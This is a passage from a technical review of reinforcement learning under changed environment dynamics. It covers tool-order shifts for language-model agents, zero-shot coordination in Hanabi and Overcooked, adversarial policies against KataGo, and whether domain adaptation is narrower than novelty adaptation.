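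The method proposed along with the benchmark, DMA\*-SH, infers the context from recent transitions. A hypernetwork, which is a network that produces weights for other networks, uses the inferred context to generate a small part of the policy's weights. This makes it easy to reverse the policy's response to a feature when the controls are reversed. The agents trained on 20 contexts in each environment and were tested on 20 new ones within the training range and 20 outside it. On the held-out tasks, DMA\*-SH outperformed domain randomisation by 58.1%.

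That average covers two kinds of environment with very different results. The scores below combine training and test contexts on a scale where 1 is the best return.

| Method | How it learns the context | Overlapping | Non-overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | It doesn't | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Context as an input | Receives the true values | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Amago | Memory of a recurrent network | 0.73 | 0.73 |
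| DMA | Infers it from recent transitions | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DMA\*-SH | Infers it and generates weights | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Domain randomisation does nearly as well as any other method when one policy can serve every context. When the controls can be reversed, it does much worse than every method with access to the context, including the plain ones. Most of the gain over domain randomisation comes from knowing or inferring the context, and the hypernetwork and related refinements add the remaining 0.08 over DMA.

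These agents had almost certainly practised with both normal and reversed controls, because the inversion factor has only two values and there were 20 training contexts. The test introduced new values of the other factor, such as the length of a pole. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent can recognise a reversal it already knows about and respond to it quickly. A robot that has only ever had normal controls would have to work out the new rule from scratch.

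### Tools that work in a different order

The dynamics can also change for software agents, when a tool they rely on starts to do something else. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in a problem setting they call OpenAgent, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The model had to answer questions about places in Beijing by calling a series of tools, for example to find a place's coordinates from its name and then a phone number from the coordinates. One copy learned from worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) and another by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers in the right format. After training, Lv and colleagues changed the tools in various ways.

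| What changed | Before training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Tools return plain text instead of structured data | 29.3% | 82.2% | 90.5% |
| A price tool applies a factor of 0.1 instead of 0.5 | 28.0% | 68.9% | 92.3% |
| The order in which tools depend on each other is reversed | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% |

The new output format changes what the agent observes, and it did almost no harm. The price tool is a clearer case of changed dynamics because the same call returns a different result. The supervised model lost 13 points overall, although only about a third of the questions concerned prices. In one example, it mentioned the new factor but still used the old one in its final answer. The reinforcement-trained model was unaffected.

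Reversing the dependencies cut the accuracy of both models by more than half. In training, a name led to coordinates, coordinates led to a phone number, and a phone number led to a name. In the test, the order was reversed, so a name led to a phone number. Both models often acted as if the training order still applied.

Unlike the robot in change C, the models had been told about the change, because the tool descriptions in their instructions gave the new order, but they failed to use this information. Lv and colleagues class this as a shift in the action space, and some tools did have new names. The new names may explain part of the drop but probably not all of it, because the reinforcement-trained model still scored at least 79% in separate tests that changed only one tool's name.

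Both trained models still did better on the reversed tools than the original model, which scored 20%. But checkpoints from earlier in supervised training scored only 13% to 17%, even though they did well when nothing had changed.

Lv and colleagues also tried supervised training in which 30% of the examples contained altered tool names, unexpected errors or unsolvable tasks. Accuracy on the reversed tools was then 9.8 points below normal. For ordinary supervised training, they report a drop of 28 points in this comparison but about 43 in their detailed results, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The altered names helped most, probably because a model that cannot rely on familiar names has to read the descriptions.

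These results come from one small model on one family of artificial tasks. Lv and colleagues found that most of the other patterns held when they replaced one tool with a real map service, but they did not repeat the reversal there. A larger model that follows its instructions more closely might handle the new order easily, but these experiments can't show whether it would.

### When training under different dynamics helps

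Agents sometimes perform better when they train in a different environment from the one where they will work. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) reported such cases in *The Indoor-Training Effect*. They named the effect after a tennis player who might learn the basic strokes better indoors, away from the wind.

Researchers built 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In some, they added random noise to the transition probabilities, so normally impossible moves happened now and then. They trained one agent in the noisy game and another in the clean one, each for 1,000 episodes, and tested both in the noisy game. In several variants, the agent trained in the clean game did better, with results averaged over 500 agents. The same thing happened with a more meaningful change in Pac-Man, where agents trained against randomly moving ghosts beat agents trained against teleporting ghosts when both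 were tested against teleporting ghosts.

This is consistent with the simulation lemma, which compares the returns of one fixed policy in two environments and doesn't address which environment is easier to learn in. With unlimited training, an agent that finds the best policy for the noisy game will do at least as well there as an agent trained in the clean game. After 1,000 episodes, though, both agents may still be far from their best policies, and noise makes it harder to tell which actions are good.

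Bono and colleagues recorded which combinations of state and action each agent had tried. When the two agents had explored much the same combinations, the one trained in the clean game tended to match or beat the one trained in the noisy game. When their exploration differed more, the agent trained in the noisy game tended to do better. This relationship was moderate in Pac-Man (correlation 0.43) and weaker in Pong (0.26).

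Most of the experiments used simple algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, so it is unclear how far the effect extends to neural networks or real robots. The effect also depends on the agent learning actions in the clean environment that still work in the changed one. An agent can learn to dodge an ordinary ghost before it learns to deal with one that teleports, because dodging is useful in both games. But a robot that practices with correct signs learns to follow them, which is the wrong habit when the signs are inverted.

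In these games, the ghosts are part of the environment, so changing the rule a ghost follows changes the transition dynamics.

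## When other agents change

Other agents are often more complicated than the ghosts in Pac-Man. They can be partners with habits of their own, or opponents that study an agent and look for its mistakes. The usual model for such settings is the stochastic game, which extends the Markov decision process to several agents. Balloch and colleagues use it in NovGrid. With two agents, it has

- a set of states $S$;
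- a set of actions for each agent;
- joint transition dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two agents' actions;
- a reward function for each agent.

If both agents always receive the same reward, the game is cooperative. If one agent's gain is always the other's loss, it is zero-sum.

### How one agent's policy becomes another's dynamics

Suppose the second agent follows a fixed policy $\mu(b \mid s)$. The first agent then faces the transition dynamics

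$$P_\mu(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \mu(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

The second agent's action no longer appears, so the problem is an ordinary MDP. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, use this reduction for an agent with an unfamiliar partner. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, use it for an attacker facing a fixed victim.

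For example, two robots meet at a doorway wide enough for one. If the first robot moves forward, it gets through only when the second waits. Moving forward therefore succeeds with probability 0.9 if the partner waits 90% of the time, but only 0.3 if the partner waits 30% of the time. The first robot's transition dynamics are very different with these two partners, even though the doorway and the motors are the same.

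The formula requires $\mu$ to depend only on the current state. If the second agent remembers earlier events, its memory is a hidden part of the state. If it learns, its changing parameters are part of the state too, and the first agent's actions affect how they change.

An unfamiliar partner with fixed behaviour is just a new context in a contextual MDP. A partner or opponent that learns makes the dynamics drift in response to what the agent does. Some opponents search for the behaviour against which this particular agent does worst, so the agent's average return against typical opponents is a poor guide to how it will do against them.

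### A second robot sets the locks

In change D of the two-door example, a second robot sets the locks before each trial. The first robot can follow the sign or do the reverse. The second robot sets the locks so that the rule the first robot used in the previous trial fails and the other rule works. In the first trial, following the sign works.

| Trial | Keeps what worked, switches after failure | Result | Alternates | Result |
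|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow | Open | Follow | Open |
| 2 | Follow | Locked | Reverse | Open |
| 3 | Reverse | Open | Follow | Open |
| 4 | Reverse | Locked | Reverse | Open |
| 5 | Follow | Open | Follow | Open |
| 6 | Follow | Locked | Reverse | Open |

Keeping a rule that worked and switching after a failure does very well in change C, where it loses only one point in the whole run. Here it wins every other trial, for an average of 0.5, which is no better than tossing a coin. Adaptation fails because the change depends on what the robot does. The robot repeats a rule after it succeeds, and repeating the rule causes it to fail.

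A longer record of each rule's success rate would not help, since each rule has worked half the time. The robot can find the pattern only if it also records its previous choice, because each rule always works after the other and never after itself. If the state includes the last rule used, D is an ordinary MDP with fixed dynamics, and a standard algorithm could learn to alternate.

Alternating works only while the second robot keeps its habit. If that robot learned the pattern and blocked the next rule in the sequence, alternating would lose every trial. Against an opponent that can predict any pattern, the first robot can do no better than choose at random, which earns 0.5 on average whatever the opponent does.

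How much an agent should adapt also depends on how much its partner adapts, because two agents that both learn can fail to coordinate. Suppose two robots each pull one of two levers and score a point when they pick the same one, and they start on different levers. If one robot switches after a failure and the other keeps its lever, they score from the second trial on. If both switch after every failure, they swap levers forever and never score.

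Some designers train agents against opponents that react. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes training a poker agent against strong agents, deliberately flawed ones and its own past versions. The past versions have frozen weights but remember earlier hands, so they still adapt to the agent.

### Coordinating with a stranger

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho et al., 2022) defines ad hoc teamwork as the problem of designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. It roughly corresponds to few-shot adaptation, because the agent can learn about its teammates as they work. This learning usually happens during the evaluation itself. *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) distinguishes this from few-shot teamwork, in which teams may practise together before the evaluation.

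Zero-shot coordination is the multi-agent counterpart of zero-shot adaptation. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) imagine designers who build agents separately. The designers can agree on a general training method but not on what the agents will do, and the agents' policies are fixed by the time they meet. An unfamiliar partner differs from an unfamiliar room because the partner's designer is also trying to make coordination work.

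Hu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they score only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time, but another pair may settle on a different one. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Both should pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can single out without agreeing beforehand.

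Their algorithm, Other-Play, turns this reasoning into a training objective. It uses a set $\Phi$ of symmetries, which are ways of relabelling states, actions and observations that leave the game unchanged. Swapping two of the 1-point levers is a symmetry, while swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. The agent trains with a partner whose policy $\pi^2$ has been relabelled at random:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

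If both agents pull lever 3, they receive a reward of 1 in ordinary training but only 1/9 on average under this objective, because relabelling can move the partner to any of the nine levers. If both pull the 0.9 lever, they receive 0.9 in either case. In practice, each agent sees its own randomly relabelled copy of the game, which is a form of domain randomisation applied to the partner's arbitrary choices.

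Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The maximum score is 25. They used permutations of the colours as the symmetries, since these leave the game unchanged. Self-play pairs an agent with the partner it trained with, and cross-play pairs it with a separately trained agent. The base method was the SAD algorithm, and some versions also learned to predict whether each card was playable.

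| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play scores are almost identical, so they can't be used to predict how well an agent will play with a partner it hasn't trained with. One SAD agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its cross-play partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Card prediction alone helped more than Other-Play alone, perhaps because it led agents to rely on facts about the cards.

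Twenty people from a board-game club then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with copies that differed only in their random seed, so coordination with near-copies poorly predicted coordination with people. Because testing with people is slow, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides artificial partners trained to play Hanabi like humans.

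Other-Play needs someone to supply the symmetries, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding them is computationally hard. They instead train agents in levels, with each level learning to play well with the level below. Hu and colleagues had tried this idea but never scored above 2.5 points in cross-play. Cui and colleagues made it competitive by training all the levels at the same time. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) learns a wider class of symmetries from the game itself. Hanabi agents trained with 11 of them scored 23.59 under the Other-Play objective, so the extra symmetries reduced performance only slightly.

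### Working out who the partner is

An agent that can observe its partner may not need a single policy that works with every partner. In *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents*, Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2020) give each partner a type $\theta$ that determines its behavior and preferences. They prove that a fixed policy without memory can do arbitrarily worse than one that knows the type.

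In one of their methods, AdaptPool, the agent prepares a best response to each type of partner it meets in training. After deployment, it estimates a new partner's type from the partner's actions, without needing rewards, and uses the policy for the most similar known type. Suppose the partner at the doorway is equally likely to be the patient type, which waits 90% of the time, or the type that waits 30% of the time. After the robot sees it wait once, the probability that it is the patient type is $0.9/(0.9+0.3) = 75\%$. After three waits in a row, the probability is 96%.

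If the estimated type is within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true one, the loss compared with knowing the type is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon\, \alpha\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{I \sqrt{2\beta\epsilon}\; r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly the rewards and the partner's behaviour change with its type, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. The influence $I$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the partner's action can alter the next state. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, $r_{\max} = 1$, the rewards are the same for every type and $\sqrt{2\beta\epsilon} = 0.02$. The loss is then at most 2 out of a possible 10 if $I = 1$, but at most 0.2 if $I = 0.1$, so misjudging a partner matters little when its influence is small. However, the guarantee requires a known type close to the new partner, so it doesn't cover a partner unlike any in training.

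Much of the recent evidence comes from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) compares methods in several kitchens. IPPO trains a pair of agents together, while FCP trains an agent with many partners taken from different runs and stages of training.

| Kitchen | IPPO, self-play | IPPO, cross-play | FCP, self-play | FCP, cross-play |
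|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 103 | 107 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 159 | 166 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 224 | 227 |

Training with varied partners removed the drop in score when agents were paired with unfamiliar partners. It also removed much of the benefit of a familiar partner, since FCP never came close to IPPO's score of 287 in the Coordination Ring. The unfamiliar partners in these tests were still trained with the same method.

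Scores with different partners are hard to compare, because a low score may mean the partner is weak. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark, therefore divides each score by the best score any known agent achieves with the same partner. An agent that earns 45 with a partner whose best known result is 60 gets 0.75. Across Overcooked, Hanabi and a foraging game, no algorithm was consistently best, and modelling the teammate helped mainly where teammates had distinct roles. The study also found that a new agent trained from scratch often falls short of the best possible score, so dividing by its score would make the normalised results look too good.

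*Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) treats the sudden replacement of teammates as a distribution shift. It recommends comparing each run with a second run that has the same random seeds but no replacement, so that the difference measures the effect of the new teammates.

Jing and colleagues tested two in-context learning methods in OvercookedV2, a version of the game where each cook sees only part of the kitchen. In-context learning may suit this problem because a record of past steps contains evidence about the partner. One method learns to imitate the progress of a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the other learns to predict an expert's action from the record. The researchers trained both on data from partners that had learned by reinforcement, then tested them with partners that followed hand-written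 rules. Both methods often did worse than random baselines, and their scores didn't improve with experience. The partners never changed their behaviour during a test, so even the easiest of the three cases was too hard for these methods.

### Language models with different conventions

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language models on nine small games. In one of them, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns 0.5 points.

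If both players know that "light on" means "cat", using the light earns 10. If Bob doesn't know what it means, guessing earns 0 on average, so strangers should remove the wall and take a guaranteed 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro (as Alice) acknowledged that neither meaning was inherently better but chose "light on" for "cat". GPT-5.2 (as Bob) decided that the natural meaning was "dog".

When GPT-5.2 played Alice, it removed the wall in about 75% of cases. This fell to about 5% when the instructions said that Bob was an identical copy, and in the remaining cases it always turned the light on. The light carried no information because it was on for both animals. Turning it on would have been sensible if it had identified the animal.

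Greater capability did not reliably help. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best strategy, but the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Among later models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

A shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the models to remove the wall consistently. It reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It also made agents too cautious in games where they could have built a convention as they played, because they kept taking the safe option. This remedy depends on independent developers adopting the same instruction, much as Other-Play depends on them adopting the same training method.

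### Opponents that search for weaknesses

Gleave and colleagues studied opponents trained to find another agent's mistakes, using simulated humanoid robots that compete at sports. The agents under attack, called victims, had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps. The attacker trained for 20 million steps against a victim that was no longer learning, and could observe the victim's actions but not its weights.

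In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% of the time. It stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Further training against this adversary cut its win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a runner that trained only against the adversary lost the ability to beat normal blockers. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had.

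Those victims were not especially skilled, so Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, a program far stronger than any human at Go. Training their adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it lost to human amateurs. It led KataGo to form a large circular group of stones and then captured the group. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

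KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from such positions. The original adversary then lost almost every game. After more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the defended program.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three kinds of defence. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won. "Visits" measures how much the defender searches before each move.

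| Defence | Defender's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on hand-written positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on more such positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separate new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| A different kind of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

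The defences did make attacks harder. The separate new adversary won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. Defending against any one known attack also took little computation, and in the nine-round contest the attacks used 18 times as much as the defences. But each defence worked mainly against attacks that had already happened. The defender usually beat every earlier adversary and still lost to the next one, although most of the attacks were variations on the same circular trap.

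This is change D on a large scale, with the attacker responding to each new policy. An attacker can practise against a frozen policy, and ordinary retraining adapts the defender only to attacks that have already appeared. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a wider variety of opponents, or updating the defender while an attacker is still learning.

### Unfamiliar observations or unfamiliar interaction

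A victim may fail because it observes something unfamiliar or because the adversary changes the effects of the victim's actions. Gleave and colleagues separated these causes by hiding the adversary's position from the runner and giving it a fixed, typical blocker position instead. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, but it lost 78% against a normal blocker, compared with 47% when it could see. The adversary had therefore been beating the runner almost entirely through what the runner observed.

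But unfamiliar observations alone did not explain the adversary's wins. Opponents that moved at random produced network activity almost as unusual as the adversary did, yet they won less than 1% of games in the running and sumo contests. In a penalty shoot-out, though, random and motionless opponents won 30% to 50%. The adversary had found particular unfamiliar observations that led to bad actions. Retraining changed how the runner failed. New adversaries won by physical interference, lying on the ground and tripping it.

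In Go, the evidence suggests that the shift is in the observations. The rules and the effect of each move stay the same, and a perfect player in a winning position could win against anyone. The adversary only changes which positions occur. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which determined whether the circle was complete, and found large differences in a few parts of KataGo's network. Training against the attack altered the same parts. The shift resembles covariate shift, except that an opponent chooses the new distribution to do as much harm as possible.

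Coordination can fail even when every observation is familiar. When Bob sees the light on, he should say "cat" with one partner and "dog" with another, so no fixed answer is right for both. This is concept shift. Seeing more lights would not help Bob unless he also learned something about his partner.

In Overcooked, the two causes are hard to separate because an unfamiliar partner both follows different conventions and leaves the kitchen in unusual states. Jing and colleagues cite criticism that standard coordination tests confuse the two. A test could separate them by putting an agent and its usual partner into the states that an unfamiliar partner produces. If the pair still does badly, the states are at least part of the problem.

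Some agents may be bad at the task itself. *DuoCook* (2026) let a single model control both cooks in a similar game, so there was no unfamiliar partner to misunderstand. The five models tested still completed only 7.5% to 35% of the orders.

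## Is domain adaptation the narrower notion?

Balloch and colleagues describe novelty adaptation as a "superset of domain shift and domain adaptation". Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Domain adaptation concerns problems where training and deployment share a feature space but differ in the distribution over it.
2. Novelty includes such differences, and also changes in an environment's dynamics and in agent interactions.
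3. Domain adaptation is therefore one part of novelty adaptation.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but premise 1 depends on a contested definition of "domain", and premise 2 depends on the assumption that every domain shift is a novelty. "Agent interactions" is also ambiguous, since it could mean how an agent's actions affect its environment or how several agents affect each other. Balloch and colleagues model the environment as a stochastic game, which suggests the second reading, but every change they built fits the first.

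### Doors, keys and the NovGrid ontology

NovGrid extends MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where an agent might have to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The software swaps in a changed version of the world at an episode the experimenter chooses. Balloch and colleagues classify these changes in three ways.

An object novelty changes something the agent doesn't control, such as a door, while an action novelty changes how the agent's own actions work. A unary novelty changes a property of one thing, such as whether a door is locked. A relational ("non-unary") novelty changes how things relate, such as which key fits the door. A barrier novelty makes the best solutions longer, a shortcut makes them shorter, and a delta leaves them equally good.

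| | Barrier | Delta | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, unary | An unlocked door is now locked | The goal is in a new place | A locked door is now unlocked |
| Object, relational | The door needs two keys instead of one | A different key opens the door | Lava becomes harmless |
| Action, unary | The agent must give the pick-up command twice | The agent can use only blue objects instead of only yellow ones | The agent can pick up a key from two squares away |
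| Action, relational | Actions no longer have certain results | Carrying a key slows the agent down, and empty hands speed it up | The agent moves two squares per step |

The last classification depends on the layout as well as the rule that changed. Suppose the shortest route takes 12 steps with the yellow key and 17 with the blue key. If the door now needs the blue key, the change is a barrier by definition, even though the table lists a change of key as a delta.

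The ontology also doesn't separate domain shift from other novelties. Moving the goal changes the starting state but not the rules, so it can be a domain shift in the narrow sense. Balloch and colleagues note that an agent trained on randomised grids may lose little when the goal moves. Locking a door may be another case, because only the starting state changes if the agent can see that the door is locked and locked doors worked the same way in training. Most of the other entries change the transition dynamics. No entry changes only how the world looks, although that is the most familiar kind of domain shift.

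### World, observation and agent novelty

Balloch and colleagues present their ontology as a more specific version of one category in a broader theory by Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*. In this theory, the world has a state $w$, and a perceptual operator turns it into an observation, which the agent uses to update its own internal state. A record $E_t$ contains every world state so far, whether or not the agent remembers it. A new state $\check{w}$ is a world novelty if it differs enough from everything in the record:

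$$\min_{w \in E_t} D_w(w, \check{w}) > \delta_w$$

Here $D_w$ measures how different two states are for the purposes of the task, and $\delta_w$ is a threshold. An observation novelty meets the same condition, but with a measure that compares what the agent can perceive. An agent novelty occurs when the agent cannot match its input to any familiar internal state, or assigns that input to a state reserved for new things. "Agent" refers to the agent's own recognition, so a change in another agent would presumably count as a change in the world.

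These types can occur separately. A transmission error in a picture of a familiar room is an observation novelty without a world novelty, and an invisible object that affects nothing the agent can see is the reverse. The 2025 paper *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* merges the three spaces (world, perception and the agent's internals) into one.

Boult and colleagues apply the theory to the pole-balancing task CartPole. The world state includes gravity, the pole's length and the force of a push on the cart, but the agent observes only the positions and speeds of the cart and pole. To compare two worlds, they start both from the same observed state, apply the same push and measure how far apart the next observations are. Changed gravity can therefore be an observation novelty even if each observation looks normal on its own.

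A novelty need not do any harm. An agent that was nearly optimal for the original CartPole did just as well under many changes in gravity or pushing force, without adapting. A constant sideways force on the cart did lower its performance, because it changed which way the agent should push. (Huang and colleagues found large losses from changed gravity in their own Cartpole experiments, but their fixed model was a learned policy, whereas this agent simulated the result of each push before choosing.)

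### Domain shifts that may not be novelties

Change A in the two-door example, where the sign reads "left" 90% of the time instead of 50%, is a problem for Premise 2. Every sign the robot meets is already in the record, so none of them is a world novelty under the formula. Boult and colleagues say that if the description of the world includes probabilities, a change in those probabilities can be a novelty without any new objects, and that world novelty can produce domain adaptation problems in this way. Premise 2 therefore needs a description of the world that includes probabilities.

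Whether change B, the sign's new colour, counts as a world or observation novelty depends on the measure of difference. That measure is relative to the task, and the sign's colour has no bearing on which door is open, so a designer could reasonably set the difference between the old and new signs to zero. The repainted sign would then be neither kind of novelty, even though the robot might fail to read it. Boult and colleagues warn designers to be careful about deciding in advance what matters to a task.

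Domain adaptation and novelty adaptation also allow different preparation. Balloch writes that in most other kinds of transfer, including domain adaptation and transfer from simulation to reality, the developer knows the target in advance, the model gets a period of fine-tuning, or both. He studies adaptation to a sudden change that the agent first encounters while working. By that standard, much of domain adaptation falls outside novelty adaptation. For example, a team that spends months preparing a policy in simulation for a particular real robot is doing domain adaptation, but the robot has not faced a sudden or unforeseen change. As research problems, the two overlap, but neither contains the other.

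### When dynamics are part of the domain

Premise 1 is true of the definition that Balloch and colleagues chose, for which they cite a survey of multi-source domain adaptation and a paper on visual control for robots. Other reinforcement learning researchers use "domain adaptation" more broadly. *A Comprehensive Survey of Cross-Domain Policy Transfer for Embodied Agents* (Niu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines a domain as an environment, a body and the dynamics they produce together.

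| Source | What makes up a domain | What may differ between domains | Are changed dynamics a domain shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovGrid | A feature space and a distribution over it | The distribution | Only if they alter the distribution |
| DARLA | States, actions, transitions and rewards | Mainly the states; transitions and rewards stay similar | Only small changes fit |
| DARC | A full decision process | Only the transitions | Yes, always |
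| Niu and colleagues | Environment, body and their dynamics | Appearance, viewpoint, dynamics or body shape | Yes |
| Balloch's dissertation | States, actions and transitions | Any of the three | Yes |

In 2020, two years before NovGrid, Eysenbach and colleagues used the name "domain adaptation for RL" for a problem in which the dynamics change. They complained that earlier work on adapting observations had ignored the dynamics. Some recent work focuses mainly on dynamics instead. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) treats changed dynamics as its main problem and adds a test with altered observations to check how general its method is. The test shifts each state in 30% of the source data by up to one standard deviation.

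Balloch's dissertation makes it hard to maintain that domain adaptation is the narrower notion. Its definition of a domain includes the transitions, so changing which key opens a door changes the domain. He writes that he studies only novelties that change both the domain and the task, so every novelty in the dissertation is a domain shift in this sense, and novelty adaptation becomes the narrower notion.

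The definition used by Niu and colleagues is also wider than NovGrid's because it allows the number of dimensions in the state and action spaces to change, which NovGrid rules out. Such a change can occur when a robot has a different body, which may have more limbs or sensors.

### Changed dynamics as a hidden context

Even under the narrow definition, redescribing the problem can turn a change in dynamics into a change in distribution. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) uses a single transition function for a family of related environments. The function takes a hidden parameter, such as the mass of a bat the agent has to swing, which stays fixed throughout a task. Contextual MDPs are more general because the context may also affect rewards, and *Contextualize Me* (2022) treats hidden-parameter MDPs as a special case of them.

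To see how the redescription works, include the context $c$ in the state. The new transition function is

$$\bar{P}(s', c' \mid s, c, a) = \begin{cases} P^c(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } c' = c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The source and target have the same function $\bar{P}$ and differ only in how often each context occurs at the start of a run. If the features are the pairs $(s, c)$, this difference is a domain shift in the narrow sense.

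Let $c$ be the colour of the key that opens a door. Suppose the yellow key works in 90% of training runs and the blue key in 10%, and an agent succeeds in 95% of yellow runs and 60% of blue ones. It then succeeds in 91.5% of training runs overall. If only the blue key works in the target, the agent will succeed in 60% of runs there, which a designer could have predicted from the training data. But if the yellow key always worked in training, there are no blue runs to learn from. The redescription is still correct, but the designer learns from it only that the new context had zero probability in training.

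So the redescription helps only if training covered the relevant contexts, or contexts close enough to generalise from. For such generalisation, *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) assumes that the contexts form an open convex set, so any mixture of two contexts is also a context. That assumption suits friction or mass, but not the colour of the key that opens a door, because there is no context halfway between needing a yellow key and needing a blue one.

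The agent also has to find out which context it is in. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) proves for a navigation problem that a policy without access to the context can do arbitrarily badly when contexts call for opposite movements. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by assuming that the agent observes the context directly. An agent that doesn't observe the context must infer it from its own experience, so it can't learn about lava without stepping on it.

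Boult and colleagues argue that no procedure for generating novelties can be complete, because any list of worlds and transformations it can produce is itself a closed world. A list of contexts has the same limit, so training on one cannot fully prepare an agent for real novelty. An engineer can add a context that describes a surprise after it happens, but by then the agent has already been trained without it.

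The same redescription works for a partner with a fixed policy. Kirk and colleagues accept that one can model other players as part of the dynamics, but they leave work on this kind of variation out of their survey because its methods are quite different and explicitly use the fact that the variation comes from other players.

### Transitions as features

Another way to bring dynamics into the narrow definition is to choose different features. Instead of single observations, let a feature be a whole transition $(s, a, s')$. For a policy that acts on the current state, the share of each transition is

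$$p(s, a, s') = d_\pi(s)\, \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a)$$

If $P$ changes for a state and action that occur in both domains, the joint distribution of $(s, a, s')$ must change too, because dividing it by the probability of $(s, a)$ gives $P$. Changed dynamics are then a feature shift by definition. Several researchers make comparisons of this kind. DARC's main classifier takes whole transitions as input, Boult and colleagues compare next states in CartPole, and Wibowo and colleagues define a shift over states, observations, actions, next states and rewards together.

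This is a good choice for detecting changes. A monitor that checks only images from the room with the door might detect nothing unusual, while one that checks transitions would detect that the yellow key no longer opens the door.

Treating transitions as features is a worse choice for describing what a policy has to cope with. When a policy picks an action, the next state doesn't exist yet, so the policy can't take the complete transition as input, although a policy with memory can receive earlier transitions. The choice also loses the distinction between covariate shift and concept shift. A sign that reads "left" more often and a sign that names the locked door both become changes in $p(x)$, and we can no longer tell from the definition whether the robot needs a new rule.

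The definition of domain shift by Wibowo and colleagues also includes rewards and observations, so it covers almost every change. They show that a change in any of their five components alters the joint distribution, provided the change affects situations that occur. This breadth makes the definition useful for a general taxonomy, but "domain shift" then means little more than "something relevant has changed". The definition also doesn't identify which component changed, and they leave the problem of finding it from data to future research.

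Even this broad choice misses changes in dynamics that the old policy never encounters, such as lava becoming safe.

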